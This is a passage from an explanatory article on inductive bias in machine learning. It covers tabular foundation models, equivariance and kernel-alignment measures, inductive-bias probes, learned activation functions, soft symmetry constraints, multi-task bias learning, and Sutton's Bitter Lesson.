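- Many columns carry almost no information. Removing up to half of them, least important first, barely affected boosted trees. Removing the uninformative columns narrowed the gap between trees and simple networks, and adding columns of random noise widened it. A learner that ignores the orientation of the data first has to find out which directions are useless. Andrew Ng proved in 2004 that the number of examples such a learner needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant columns.
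- The researchers also smoothed the training labels, by averaging each with the labels of similar rows. Mild smoothing clearly lowered the accuracy of the trees but hardly affected the networks. This suggests that the true functions contain abrupt changes, which trees can learn and networks tend to miss.

In the terms used here, the networks' bias was of the wrong kind. They favoured gradual functions and ignored which column was which.

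The ranking has changed since 2022. *Beyond IID* compared 11 models on 142 datasets. Open-source foundation models were competitive or ahead on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Trees and conventional networks still led on larger tables, and on tasks where the test rows came from a group, such as a hospital, absent from the training data. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that by September 2026 foundation models had replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks. The company's own model also came first overall on the broader *Beyond IID* benchmark, although tuned conventional networks still led on grouped, time-ordered and large tables.

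The new models are neural networks, but rotating the columns can still change their predictions. *TabPFN* (2022), which introduced the first of the series, repeated the rotation test. Rotation made boosted trees much worse, and it also hurt the foundation model, though less. TabPFN-3.5 also receives each value's rank within its column. Taking a column's logarithm doesn't change these ranks, just as it doesn't change how a tree can split the data.

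Researchers still debate where tabular foundation models get their bias. The usual account is that the models learn a prior from millions of synthetic tables. Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a transformer on a single table about colleges, and it performed nearly as well as a random forest on two unrelated collections of tasks. They argue that such models mainly learn to find relevant labelled rows and combine their labels. If so, a designer can't infer a model's bias from the list of tables used to train it.

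The result of a rotation test applies only to the dataset tested. Rotating the columns hurt trees on ordinary tables, where each column has a meaning, but it helped the foundation model on compressed image features, because the useful information was in the distances between images.

Some structures are rules behind whole environments, and removing them takes more work. Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, built a control environment with nearly the same statistics as the original but without its rule. The task was a game on a board of seven by seven covered tiles. Clicking a tile reveals it as red or blue, and the player tries to uncover every red tile while revealing as few blue ones as possible. A small set of rules, applied over and over, arranged the red tiles into chains, trees or loops. The researchers made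 the control boards as follows:

1. They trained a neural network to guess the colour of one hidden tile from the other 48, using the boards made by the rules.
2. They started from a random board, hid one tile and coloured it red with the probability that the network gave.
3. They did the same for each of the 49 tiles in random order, and went through the whole board 20 times.

The two sets of boards did not differ significantly in the balance of red and blue, in how often neighbouring tiles matched, or in how often three tiles in a chain of neighbours matched.

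The researchers trained two LSTM agents for a million games each, one on boards made by the rules and the other on control boards. Each agent played many different boards so that it could learn what they had in common, which is called meta-learning. Separate groups of 25 people played each kind without training. People did better on the boards made by the rules, where they revealed fewer blue tiles, but the agents did better on the control boards. An agent that had learned the rules should have done worse without them. People also did better on control boards that obeyed the rules by chance than on other control boards, while the agents did not. If the agents had only been tested on new boards made by the rules, they could have scored well without anyone noticing these differences.

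In *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the comparison with eight rules, including symmetry, copying and rectangles. People again did better on boards with a rule than on the controls, which had none. On average, the agents did about equally well on both, and slightly better on the controls. People did better than the agents on the boards with rules but worse on the controls.

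The control boards matched the originals only on patterns of up to three tiles, and even those patterns differed for two of the eight rules. A neural network also generated the control boards, so they may contain patterns that are easy for neural networks to learn, which could explain part of the agents' success on them.

### 6. Measure the fit directly

Several measures try to quantify how well a bias matches a task, and each leaves something out.

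To test whether a dataset has a symmetry, we can transform a random half of the inputs and train a classifier to distinguish them from the other half. If the classifier does no better than chance, the transformed inputs resemble ones that already occur in the data. In 2025 Hannah Lawrence and colleagues ran this kind of test on standard datasets of three-dimensional point clouds. Several had strongly preferred orientations, although model designers often treat orientation as irrelevant in such data.

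The test uses only inputs, not labels. With digits and half-turns, a classifier would spot an upside-down 4, which means the symmetry is extrinsic there. It could not spot an upside-down 6, because that looks like a 9. The symmetry does most harm in this case, since the two digits have different labels. To find such cases, we have to compare labels within each set of inputs that the symmetry links, as in the calculation of the error floor from a wrong symmetry. The test also covers only transformations the designer has thought of.

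**Symmetry in the model.** *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) measures how far a trained network departs from a symmetry. Suppose a model's estimate of a cat's horizontal position is always 1.1 times the true position p. If we shift the image by t, run the model and shift the answer back by t, we get 1.1(p + t) − t = 1.1p + 0.1t, which changes at a rate of 0.1 as t increases. The Lie derivative is this rate at t = 0, and it is zero for a perfectly equivariant model. The local equivariance error is the squared size of the derivative, averaged over the data and divided by the number of outputs. In this example it is 0.01.

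Gruver and colleagues applied the measure to hundreds of image classifiers. Vision transformers were often more shift-equivariant after training than convolutional networks, even though only the convolutional networks have shift symmetry built in. Larger and more accurate models tended to be more equivariant whatever their design, so architecture alone is a poor guide to a trained network's symmetry. The researchers also split the equivariance error among the layers and found that much of it came from ordinary steps, such as shrinking an image or applying a nonlinear function to each unit. These steps can turn fine detail into false coarse patterns, which move by the wrong amount when the image shifts.

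The measure covers only small, continuous transformations, so it misses mirror reflections. A model that tolerates a shift of half a pixel may also fail when an object moves across the picture. A low error is desirable only if the task has the symmetry, which the measure doesn't test because it describes only the model.

*SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) proposes two scores for each layer that do not require a formula for how the layer's output should change. One score measures whether information about position survives a transformation in some form, and the other measures whether it stays in the same form. In a network that classifies small photographs, training on rotated, shifted and resized copies raised both scores in the deepest layer, the first from about 0.45 to 0.62 and the second from about 0.28 to 0.41. These scores also do not show whether the task has the symmetry.

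**Kernel–task alignment.** A kernel is the measure of similarity that kernel regression uses. In 2001 Nello Cristianini and colleagues proposed a score for how well a kernel suits a set of labels. If the labels y are +1 or −1 and K is the table of similarities between all pairs of inputs, the alignment is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ · ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. An alignment of 1 is the best possible.

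In a set of four blocks, a blue cube, a blue sphere, a red cube and a red sphere, only the cubes are stable. A kernel that gives 1 to two blocks of the same shape and −1 to two of different shapes has an alignment of 1 with stability. The equivalent kernel for colour has an alignment of 0, and the sum of the two kernels has an alignment of 0.71. Such a match matters because, as Abdulkadir Canatar and colleagues showed in 2021, error in kernel regression falls faster with data when more of the true function lies along the directions that the kernel weights most heavily.

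The score is only as informative as the labelled examples. With just the blue cube and the red sphere, the colour kernel also has an alignment of 1. The similarities that a neural network computes also change during training, so the alignment at the start may be a poor guide to the alignment at the end.

The marginal likelihood is the total prior probability of the hypotheses that fit the training labels. It equals the product of the probabilities that the learner gives to each label after learning from the earlier ones. A learner whose bias suits the data should predict the labels well from the start, and so have a high marginal likelihood.

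We can work this out for the eight kinds of block, where again only cubes are stable. Each learner below has a uniform prior over its own hypotheses. It sees the small blue cube and the small red sphere, then any four more blocks.

| Learner | Probability of the first two labels | Probability of all six labels |
|---|---|---|
| Allows all 256 sortings | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Uses only shape | 1/4 | 1/4 |
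| Uses only colour | 1/4 | 0 |
| Calls all blocks stable or none | 0 | 0 |

The learner whose bias is too weak assigns probability to sortings that never occur, so its score halves with every label. The learner whose bias is too strong can only label the blocks all stable or all unstable, so it scores zero once the data include one of each. The colour learner, whose bias is of the wrong kind, scores the same as the shape learner until a label contradicts it. These scores can be computed without held-out data.

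In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues objected that the marginal likelihood measures how well the prior predicts the training data, while designers want to know how well the trained model will predict new data. The two measures can rank learners differently. Suppose another learner starts out 99.9% sure that every block is stable and gives the remaining 0.1% to "cubes are stable". Its marginal likelihood on the six labels is 0.001, but after the first sphere rolls away it is certain of the right answer and predicts the last two blocks perfectly. The learner that allows all 256 sortings has a marginal likelihood of 1/64, about 16 times higher, but can only guess about those two blocks.

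Lotfi and colleagues suggested using the probability of the later labels given the earlier ones. Given the first two labels, the surprised learner assigns the other four a probability of 1, and the learner with all 256 sortings assigns them 1/16. The result depends on how many labels we treat as given. For large networks, nobody can compute either quantity exactly, and a poor approximation can rank the models wrongly.

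**How much bias a task requires.** Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, measured the task instead of the learner. They start from a very broad set of hypotheses and ask what fraction of those that fit the training data also do well on new data. The required bias is the negative logarithm of that fraction:

I = −log P(test error ≤ ε | the hypothesis fits the training data).

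In the blocks example, 64 sortings fit the first two labels and only one is right, so a learner needs six more bits to find it. If the learner may make one mistake among the eight blocks, seven of the 64 sortings are acceptable, and the learner needs about 3.2 bits. Each further label supplies one of the six bits needed for a perfect answer.

Nobody can count the hypotheses for a real task, so Boopathy and colleagues derived an upper bound on the bias a task requires and approximated it. They assumed that the examples of each class lie evenly on a sphere and that the hypotheses vary no faster than the task demands. The estimate grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which the data vary, but only polynomially with the detail in each dimension. Adding random noise to the inputs creates new dimensions and can therefore make a task much harder. The estimated bias was lowest for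 handwritten digits, higher for small colour photographs and higher still for the much larger ImageNet collection. It was far higher for tasks in which an agent sees only part of the state than for tasks in which it sees everything.

The order is plausible, but the absolute numbers depend heavily on the starting set of hypotheses and are far larger than the size of any practical model. The measure also gives the amount of bias but not its direction. Boopathy and colleagues infer a model's bias from its accuracy, so a vision transformer that beats a convolutional network on ImageNet counts as having more bias, even though its architecture restricts it less. The measure is therefore useful for comparing tasks but not for finding out what is wrong with a particular learner.

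### 7. Test the model on cases the data leave open

We can also study a trained model's bias by giving it a little data on a new question and seeing how it predicts the rest. Vafa and colleagues built the inductive-bias probe to do this. They first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' next positions.

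They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this force from the two masses and the distance between the bodies, so a network that had learned the mechanics should need little extra data. For our solar system, the network received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and searched for the formula that best described its output. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. In one, the force depended on a single mass and not on distance. When they used a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

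The general version of the probe has four steps:

1. Choose the state that ought to matter, such as the masses, positions and velocities of the bodies, or the position on a game board.
2. Make many small datasets in which the label depends only on that state.
3. Train a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Check whether inputs with the same state receive the same predictions, and whether inputs with different states often receive different ones.

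Vafa and colleagues ran this probe on the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. Five kinds of network trained to continue games made a legal move their top choice about 90% of the time or more. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to continue games had not given the trained one a bias towards the board. The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves, which is all that predicting a legal move requires. Networks that scored better on the probe also learned to answer new questions about the board better.

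The probe requires someone to propose the state. A low score shows that the model does not extrapolate from that state, but finding out what it uses instead takes further guesses.

Liu and colleagues attributed the transformer's failure to learn Newton's law to its built-in biases. With 7,000 bins per axis, the network represented space poorly, and without good distances it could hardly compute a force. They switched to plain coordinates with training noise, and then limited the number of past positions the network received. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force, so two positions are enough if the network computes the force. With a context of two positions, a linear formula could recover the force from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect).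 With a context of 100 positions, R² was about 0.9, and the network encoded the size and shape of the ellipse instead.

The network with the long context predicted the orbit more accurately, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. A designer who compared only prediction error would therefore have kept that network, even though it did not compute forces well. Which bias fits depends on what the designer wants to do with the model next. However, Liu and colleagues used a simpler version of the original task. The probe also tests whether a network would use the force on a new problem, and being able to read the force from inside the network does not prove that it would.

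Models can differ in this way even when they have the same design. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. The classifiers were about equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted images, such as those with altered contrast. The training data and design allowed several solutions, and the random starting point determined which one each classifier learned.

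CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many levels, always with the coin at the far right. Running to the right-hand end earned the same reward on these levels as seeking the coin, so testing on new levels of the same kind could not distinguish the two policies. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents missed the coin much less often when a small share of their training levels had it in a random place.

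## Methods that fit the bias to the task

A test may show that a learner has the wrong kind of bias without showing which kind would be right. A program can do part of the search for a better bias, usually with two levels of learning. An inner learner trains with a fixed bias, and an outer learner adjusts that bias to improve the inner learner's results on held-out data.

### The two-level loop

Suppose the inner learner fits y = wx to a single training example, x = 1 and y = 3, with a penalty of λw² on the weight. It minimises (w − 3)² + λw², which gives w = 3/(1 + λ). The held-out example is x = 1 and y = 2, so the prediction is off by 1 when λ = 0 (w = 3) and correct when λ = 0.5 (w = 2). To find the better λ, the outer learner calculates how the held-out error changes with λ, moves λ a little in the direction that lowers the error, and runs the inner learner again.

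If the outer learner used the training example instead, it would set λ to 0, because any penalty raises the training error. So training error alone can't show that a stronger bias would help.

A designer who trains with every class in a nested series and keeps the one with the lowest validation error runs the same loop by hand, with one setting to adjust. In both cases, the outer level can overfit too. If it compares N biases on n held-out examples, the measured error of the one it selects understates the true error by up to √(ln N / (2n)) on average. With 1,000 biases, this bound is about 19 percentage points for 100 examples and about two for 10,000.

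### Learning an activation function

Each unit in a neural network applies an activation function to its total input. The most common choice in the past decade was the ReLU, which returns the input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Earlier work had traced much of a network's simplicity bias to this choice, so Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used an outer learner to design the function. They represented it as straight segments joining about 50 points between −5 and 5, and the outer learner set the height of each point. These segments can approximate a ReLU, a wave or a jagged line equally easily. Many earlier methods had represented the function with a small ReLU network, which brings back the simplicity bias.

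The loop has these steps:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a validation part.
2. Give the network new random weights.
3. Train the weights while the activation function stays fixed.
4. Measure the error on the validation part, and move the heights in the direction that lowers it.
5. Repeat with one more training step in the inner loop each time, and stop when the validation results get worse.

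Using a new split and new weights in each round keeps the function from being tailored to only one network. The researchers then froze the function, trained new networks with it in the ordinary way and compared them with ReLU networks.

They also measured how complex the trained networks' functions were. They tracked the output along a straight line from one training input to another, subtracted the straight line between its two end values, and added up every rise and fall in what remained. A linear function scores 0. An output that goes from 0 to 1, back to 0 and up to 1 again, in three equal stretches, scores about 2.7.

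### Where simplicity suits the task and where it doesn't

The learned functions brought almost no gain on four standard image classification datasets, with slight improvements only on house numbers and small photographs. A search that started from a ReLU ended at a smooth curve much like the GeLU, which many current networks use, and one that started from a flat line at zero ended at a small wave that did about as well. Researchers developed ReLU networks largely on image tasks, so it is not surprising that these networks already suited such tasks.

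Teney and colleagues then kept the images and changed only the form of the answer. The network had to output the class number, from 0 to 9, as a quantity, and they rounded the result to the nearest class. This is harder because most classes are numbered arbitrarily, and the output has to jump between those numbers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Activation function | Handwritten digits | Clothing | House numbers | Photographs |
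|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 76.7 | 73.9 | 42.9 | 16.1 |
| Learned on the same dataset | 79.7 | 75.1 | 54.1 | 22.6 |
| Learned on the photographs | 57.6 | 74.5 | 41.0 | 22.6 |
| Learned on all four datasets | 76.2 | 72.8 | 45.0 | 17.4 |

The functions learned for this task were more irregular, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On this task, accuracy rose with complexity, but it did not in ordinary classification.

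The researchers next used 16 of the tabular datasets that Grinsztajn and colleagues had collected. ReLU networks generally did worse than boosted trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap. The much simpler function tanh(αx), with its single parameter α chosen on validation data, also closed it. The best version applied a separate learned function to each column before the first layer, and it sometimes beat the trees. These functions produced abrupt changes aligned with the columns, the structure that trees exploit and the rotation test removes.

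Accuracy peaked at low complexity on some of the 16 tables, where ReLU networks did quite well, and at much higher complexity on others, where the gain was larger. The researchers tuned the trees and reused the ReLU networks' learning rates for the learned functions, so the comparison did not favor the learned functions.

### Choosing which feature a network learns

In another experiment, each image was a collage of a handwritten digit and a small photograph. Both parts predicted the label in the training set, so a network could fit the data using either one. Two test sets showed which part a network used, because only the digit predicted the label in one and only the photograph did in the other. The ReLU networks relied on the digit, which is the simpler feature. When only the photograph was informative, they did no better than chance (10%).

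Teney and colleagues ran the outer loop twice, once with validation images in which only the digit predicted the label and once with images in which only the photograph did. The training images were the same both times, but each run produced a function that steered new networks towards the part of the image that predicted the label in validation. Only the validation images contained information about which feature mattered, so the method cannot be used in this way without such images.

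Even with this steering, accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digits. The most successful runs also limited the size of each layer's weights, because large weights change how complex a network's functions tend to be.

### Learning arithmetic faster

Networks that learn modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 27, often show a delay called grokking. They fit the training examples early but predict new ones correctly only much later. In one study, a network with a learned activation function reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than a ReLU network, with almost no delay. The learned function looked like a sine wave, which suits this task because the remainders also repeat, returning to zero every 27 numbers.

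This supports the view that grokking comes from a mismatch between the network's bias and the task. But some networks with learned activation functions began to overfit when training continued, while ReLU networks that had finally learned the task kept their accuracy. Teney and colleagues could not explain the difference.

### How far a learned bias carries

A bias learned on one task is most useful if it also helps on others. The researchers tested every learned function on 22 algorithmic tasks, including additions, divisions and combinations of permutations. ReLU networks averaged 19.9% accuracy across the 22, while functions learned on just one of the tasks averaged 54.0%. A function learned on all the tasks together averaged 61.5%, but this is a weaker indication of transfer because the outer learner had already seen every task.

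Transfer was much less reliable among the four image datasets. The function learned on photographs cut accuracy on handwritten digits by 19 points (see the table above), and the function learned on all four datasets raised accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. Transfer was unreliable even though all four are image tasks with ten classes, so it is hard to tell beforehand which tasks are related closely enough to share a bias.

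A follow-up study, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), applied the idea to small transformers. The researchers replaced the GeLU and softmax functions with adjustable ones, which they trained on about a fifth of the data, and trained the weights on the rest. To keep the functions from adapting to one set of weights, they simultaneously trained several networks that shared the functions but had different starting weights. Then they froze the functions and trained new transformers from scratch.

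On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the new designs learned two to three times as fast as a standard transformer. They also helped with copying sequences, which standard transformers fail to do at lengths beyond those in training. The weights were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols and the functions on sequences of 2 to 15, so the outer level favoured functions that worked at lengths the weights had not been trained on. Accuracy on even longer sequences improved but was far from perfect.

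These gains were mostly specific to the task. After a fixed number of training steps, the design optimised for memorising number pairs was 43 points more accurate than a standard transformer on that task, but 10 points less accurate at finding an item in a list and 15 points less accurate at copying. The design optimised for nested arithmetic had at least 13% higher perplexity than the standard transformer on all seven datasets of English text and computer code. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one, so higher is worse.

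Designs optimised for text performed slightly better than the standard one, and most of the gains carried over to other text. Standard transformers therefore seem to suit language quite well already, much as ReLU networks suit image classification. Teney and colleagues note that their networks were tiny by current standards.

### Starting simple inside a flexible family

The outcome of such a search depends on where it starts. A search that began from a ReLU ended near a ReLU, while one that began from a flat line found a different function that was sometimes better. In the transformer study, the learned replacements for softmax barely matched it on text, and versions that started as imitations of softmax hardly changed. The starting point therefore acts as a preference, which a designer can choose by starting from a simple member of a flexible family.

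Attention illustrates why this might help. An attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, scores each stored position by how well it matches the current query, then takes a weighted sum of the stored values, with weights based on the scores. Linear attention uses the scores themselves as weights. Softmax attention raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of these exponentials, so its weights are positive and sum to one.

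Suppose the context contains three examples of y = 2x, (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, 2), and the task is to predict y at x = 3. If each example's score is its x times the query's x, the scores are 3, −3 and 3. Linear attention multiplies each score by that example's y and averages the results, which gives (6 + 6 + 6)/3 = 6, the right answer. Softmax attention can only return a weighted average of 2, −2 and 2, so its answer can't exceed 2. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites experiments on linear regression in which one linear attention head did at least as well as two softmax heads.

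*What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?* (2026) proves that the simple form of linear attention can learn only the linear part of a relation from the examples in its context. If y = x², the examples (2, 4) and (−2, 4) cancel out, and the layer predicts 0 everywhere.

Softmax attention has the advantage over linear attention when the task is to look something up. Suppose the matching position scores 10, 99 others score 1 or −1 at random, and every stored value is of similar size. Linear attention gives the right value a weight of 10, but the random contributions of the other 99 typically add up to about the same size and obscure it. Softmax gives the right position over 99% of the weight. In *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, Duranthon and colleagues (2026) studied a task of this kind, in which the output depends on one token at a random position. With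 unlimited data, softmax attention reached the lowest possible error and linear attention did not. With limited data, softmax did not reach that minimum but always beat linear attention.

A polynomial can connect linear attention and softmax. Let the weight for a score s be c₁s + c₂s² + c₃s³, and start with c₁ = 1 and the rest at zero, which is linear attention. On the regression task, changing the coefficients brings no benefit. On the lookup task, training can raise c₃, and the cubic term then gives the right position a weight of about 1,000, against noise of about 10 from the others. Since eˢ is a sum of such powers, adding more terms brings the family closer to softmax. The learner therefore keeps the simple form unless a more complex one fits the data better. How well this works in practice depends on whether training can find the better coefficients, and attempts to replace softmax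 on text show that this can be difficult.

### Constraints that can give way

The same idea applies to symmetry. Finzi, Benton and Wilson (2021), in *Residual Pathway Priors for Soft Equivariance Constraints*, turned a built-in symmetry into a preference. Each layer is the sum of two layers, one that must obey the symmetry and one that is free, with a much heavier penalty on the free one. *Regularizing Towards Soft Equivariance Under Mixed Symmetries* (2023) writes the penalty as

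‖W₁‖²/2σ₁² + ‖W₂‖²/2σ₂²,

where W₁ holds the weights of the symmetric part, W₂ those of the free part, and σ₂ is much smaller than σ₁.

Suppose a layer has two weights, and the symmetry requires them to be equal. Each weight is the sum of a shared number, with prior variance σ₁² = 100, and a number of its own, with prior variance σ₂² = 1. The penalty is 0.045 for the weights 3 and 3, because the shared number accounts for almost all of both. It is 0.055 for 3.1 and 2.9, and 9 for 3 and −3. The learner will still choose 3 and −3 over 3 and 3 if they reduce the training loss by more than the difference in penalty. Finzi and colleagues point out that symmetric weights have an advantage whatever the values of σ₁ and σ₂, because both the shared and the individual numbers can produce them, while only the individual numbers can produce differences between weights.

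They tested the method on simulated physical systems, including a double pendulum, with ten runs for each setting:

- When the symmetry was exact, the method did about as well as a network with the symmetry built in.
- When the symmetry was approximate, for example because wind blew on the pendulum, the method beat both the symmetric network and an unconstrained one.
- When the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong symmetry, it did as well as the unconstrained network, while the symmetric network failed.

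They also built a network biased toward acting like a convolutional one and compared it with a convolutional network and a fully connected one. They tested all three on small photographs, where convolution suits the data, and on four tabular datasets reshaped into images, where it doesn't. The table below gives the percentage of wrong answers for the photographs and the mean squared error for the tabular datasets.

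| Network | Photographs | Energy | Fertility | Pendulum | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 37.6 | 0.39 | 0.049 | 4.65 | 0.66 |
| Prefers convolution | 12.6 | 0.73 | 0.060 | 4.25 | 0.69 |
| Convolutional | 12.0 | 1.34 | 0.076 | 4.63 | 0.79 |

On the photographs, the preference gave nearly all of the benefit of the restriction. On three of the four tables, the network with the preference had an average error between those of the other two networks, but results varied widely between runs, especially on the energy data.

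Someone still has to set the strength of the preference. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* uses a version that multiplies the penalty on the free part by an adjustable number β, and cautions that this involves a trade-off. Finzi and colleagues found that the exact settings mattered little as long as the penalty on the symmetric part was light enough.

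Results on simulated robots were more mixed. Finzi and colleagues trained models to predict a robot's movements. After 100 steps, the models' error was 2.75% for a swimming robot, compared with 3.9% for plain networks, but 20% for a four-legged robot, compared with 16%. In a separate test, agents that used the layers to learn to move learned faster in most environments, but training became unstable on the humanoid. The researchers suspect that some of the layers amplify badly scaled inputs. The designer must also state how every number in the robot's state changes under the symmetry, and it is easy to make mistakes. For example, the designer must identify which numbers are velocities and which are joint angles.

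### Learning a bias from many tasks

The methods so far adjust a bias for one task, or test it on a few others. In Baxter's model, published in 2000, an outer learner sees many tasks drawn from an environment, which is a probability distribution over tasks. The outer learner gets m examples of each of n tasks and chooses one hypothesis class from a given family. Inner learners then use that class for new tasks from the same environment.

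In the main example, the outer learner chooses a set of features, such as the strokes and loops that help to recognise any handwritten character, and each task needs only a simple rule that uses those features. Baxter showed that the number of examples needed per task grows as

m = O(k + W/n),

where k is the number of features and W measures the complexity of the set of possible feature maps. Each task has to learn its own k weights, but the n tasks share the job of learning the features. Suppose k = 10 and W = 10,000, and ignore the constants:

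| Tasks | Examples per task | Examples in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,010 | 10,010 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 10,100 |
| 100 | 110 | 11,000 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 |

Learning 100 tasks takes about 10% more examples in total than learning one. A new task from the same environment then needs about ten examples, because the features have already been learned.

Two papers that Baxter wrote in the 1990s and posted online in 2019 qualify this result. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) gives the general form O(a + b/n), but only as an upper limit on the number of examples. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019) points out that an upper limit alone does not prove that learning tasks together needs fewer examples than learning them separately. It also shows that a learner that already knows the right prior gains nothing from further tasks. The benefit comes entirely from learning the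 bias, so it is largest when W is large compared with k.

Baxter's outer learner has its own bias, because someone must supply the family of classes from which it chooses, which Baxter calls the hyper-bias. If no class in the family suits the environment, more tasks won't help. The model also assumes that new tasks come from the same environment as the old ones, which earlier tasks cannot prove, as the count of task lists showed. Baxter warns that in practice it is not always clear which tasks belong together, and that grouping too many can make learning worse.

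TabPFN, the first of the tabular foundation models described earlier, follows the same plan. Its environment is the program that generates synthetic training tables according to rules the designers wrote. To minimise log loss over many tables, the transformer has to weight each possible rule by how often the program uses it and how well it fits the labelled rows, which is Bayes' rule with those frequencies as the prior.

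Suppose the generator made tables about blocks, and stability depended only on shape in 90% of them and only on colour in the other 10%. Given a stable small blue cube and an unstable small red sphere, a well-trained transformer would predict with 90% confidence that a small blue sphere is unstable. If the designers had swapped the two percentages, it would predict with 90% confidence that the sphere is stable. The designers still choose the bias, but indirectly, through the generator.

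According to Prior Labs, these models now lead on standard benchmarks of real tables, but not on tables that are large, ordered in time or divided into groups. In the last two cases, new rows differ systematically from the labelled ones. Shaheen and colleagues' experiment on a single table does not settle how much of the models' success comes from the learned prior.

### Hand-set and adaptive parts of an agent

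Reinforcement learning had an early test of whether adaptive parts can replace a designer's choices. In 2019 Hessel and colleagues took an agent for Atari games and replaced four settings that researchers had worked out by hand:

- **Planning horizon.** After each update, the agent changed its discount factor in whatever direction would have increased the undiscounted return on its next stretch of experience.
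- **Reward size.** The agent rescaled its estimates of the return by their running average and spread instead of clipping rewards to the range from −1 to 1.
- **Repeated actions.** The agent chose how many times to repeat each action, up to six, instead of always repeating it four times.
- **Input.** An LSTM network read the raw screen, in place of a simpler network that saw four small grey images at a time.

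In the nine-cell corridor, an agent that started with a discount factor of 0.95, a poor choice there, learned to lower it and matched the best fixed value. On 57 Atari games, the learned discount factor did slightly better than the hand-set one. The horizon it settled on grew to almost 1,000 steps in some games and shrank in others, which no single fixed value could do. An agent with a recurrent network and the raw screen as input also beat one with the standard input. Learning how many times to repeat each action did almost as well as always repeating it four times.

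Reward clipping still clearly outperformed the adaptive method overall. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping not only makes rewards comparable in size but also makes the agent seek frequent rewards over large ones, which is a good strategy in many Atari games. The adaptive method reproduced only the effect on scale. However, the adaptive method did much better on several games where the clipped agent was stuck with a poor policy, so the hand-set bias helped on average but hurt in some games.

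The researchers then moved both agents to 28 simulated control tasks, such as balancing and walking, without further tuning. On average, the adaptive agent did much better than the hand-set agent and also beat an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few. The rewards already lay between 0 and 1, so clipping had no effect on them. The hand-set agent's worse results must therefore have come from its other settings or from the lack of rescaling.

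Hessel and colleagues still set by hand the speed at which the adaptive agent's discount factor changed, the limit of six repetitions and the length of experience used for each outer update (15 steps). Such choices matter because the outer learner can only favour what its own measure rewards. For example, the networks that learned not to explore the two-armed bandit were trained by an outer loop whose lifetimes were too short for exploration to be worthwhile.

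## Whether a matched bias still matters with more data and compute

A good bias can reduce the number of training examples or the compute a learner needs, but designing it takes time. Much more data and compute are now available, so many researchers think learners should learn most of a task's structure from data. Others have tested learners with a correct built-in bias at increasing scale and found that they keep their advantage over learners without it. Some of the disagreement comes from treating examples, compute and design time as one quantity.

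### The case for leaving knowledge out

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known argument against building in human knowledge. Researchers usually plan as if their computation were fixed, which would leave human knowledge as one of the few ways to improve a program. But the price of computation keeps falling exponentially, and within a few years general methods that can use the extra computation, mainly search and learning, overtake methods built on human knowledge.

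Sutton draws his evidence from 70 years of AI research. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture the special structure of the game. The same happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but he argues that its benefit levels off in the long run and that it complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

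Sutton lists symmetries among the things not to build in, but the historical cases are weaker support for leaving them out. Most of the built-in knowledge that was outperformed in those cases described how people think they play games or recognize speech, which is at best roughly true, while some symmetries of physics are exact. In Sutton's computer vision example, the successful networks still used convolution and certain invariances. However, vision transformers do not have shift symmetry built in, and Gruver and colleagues found that after training they were often more shift-equivariant than convolutional networks.

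### What data can override

Learning theory explains why built-in knowledge might help at first and hurt later. Suppose a learner considers many hypotheses and gives the true one a prior of 1/1,024. Its total log loss is then at most ten bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the truth from the start. A correct preference can therefore reduce the total loss by at most ten bits over all of training, or 0.1 bits per example after 100 examples and 0.00001 after a million.

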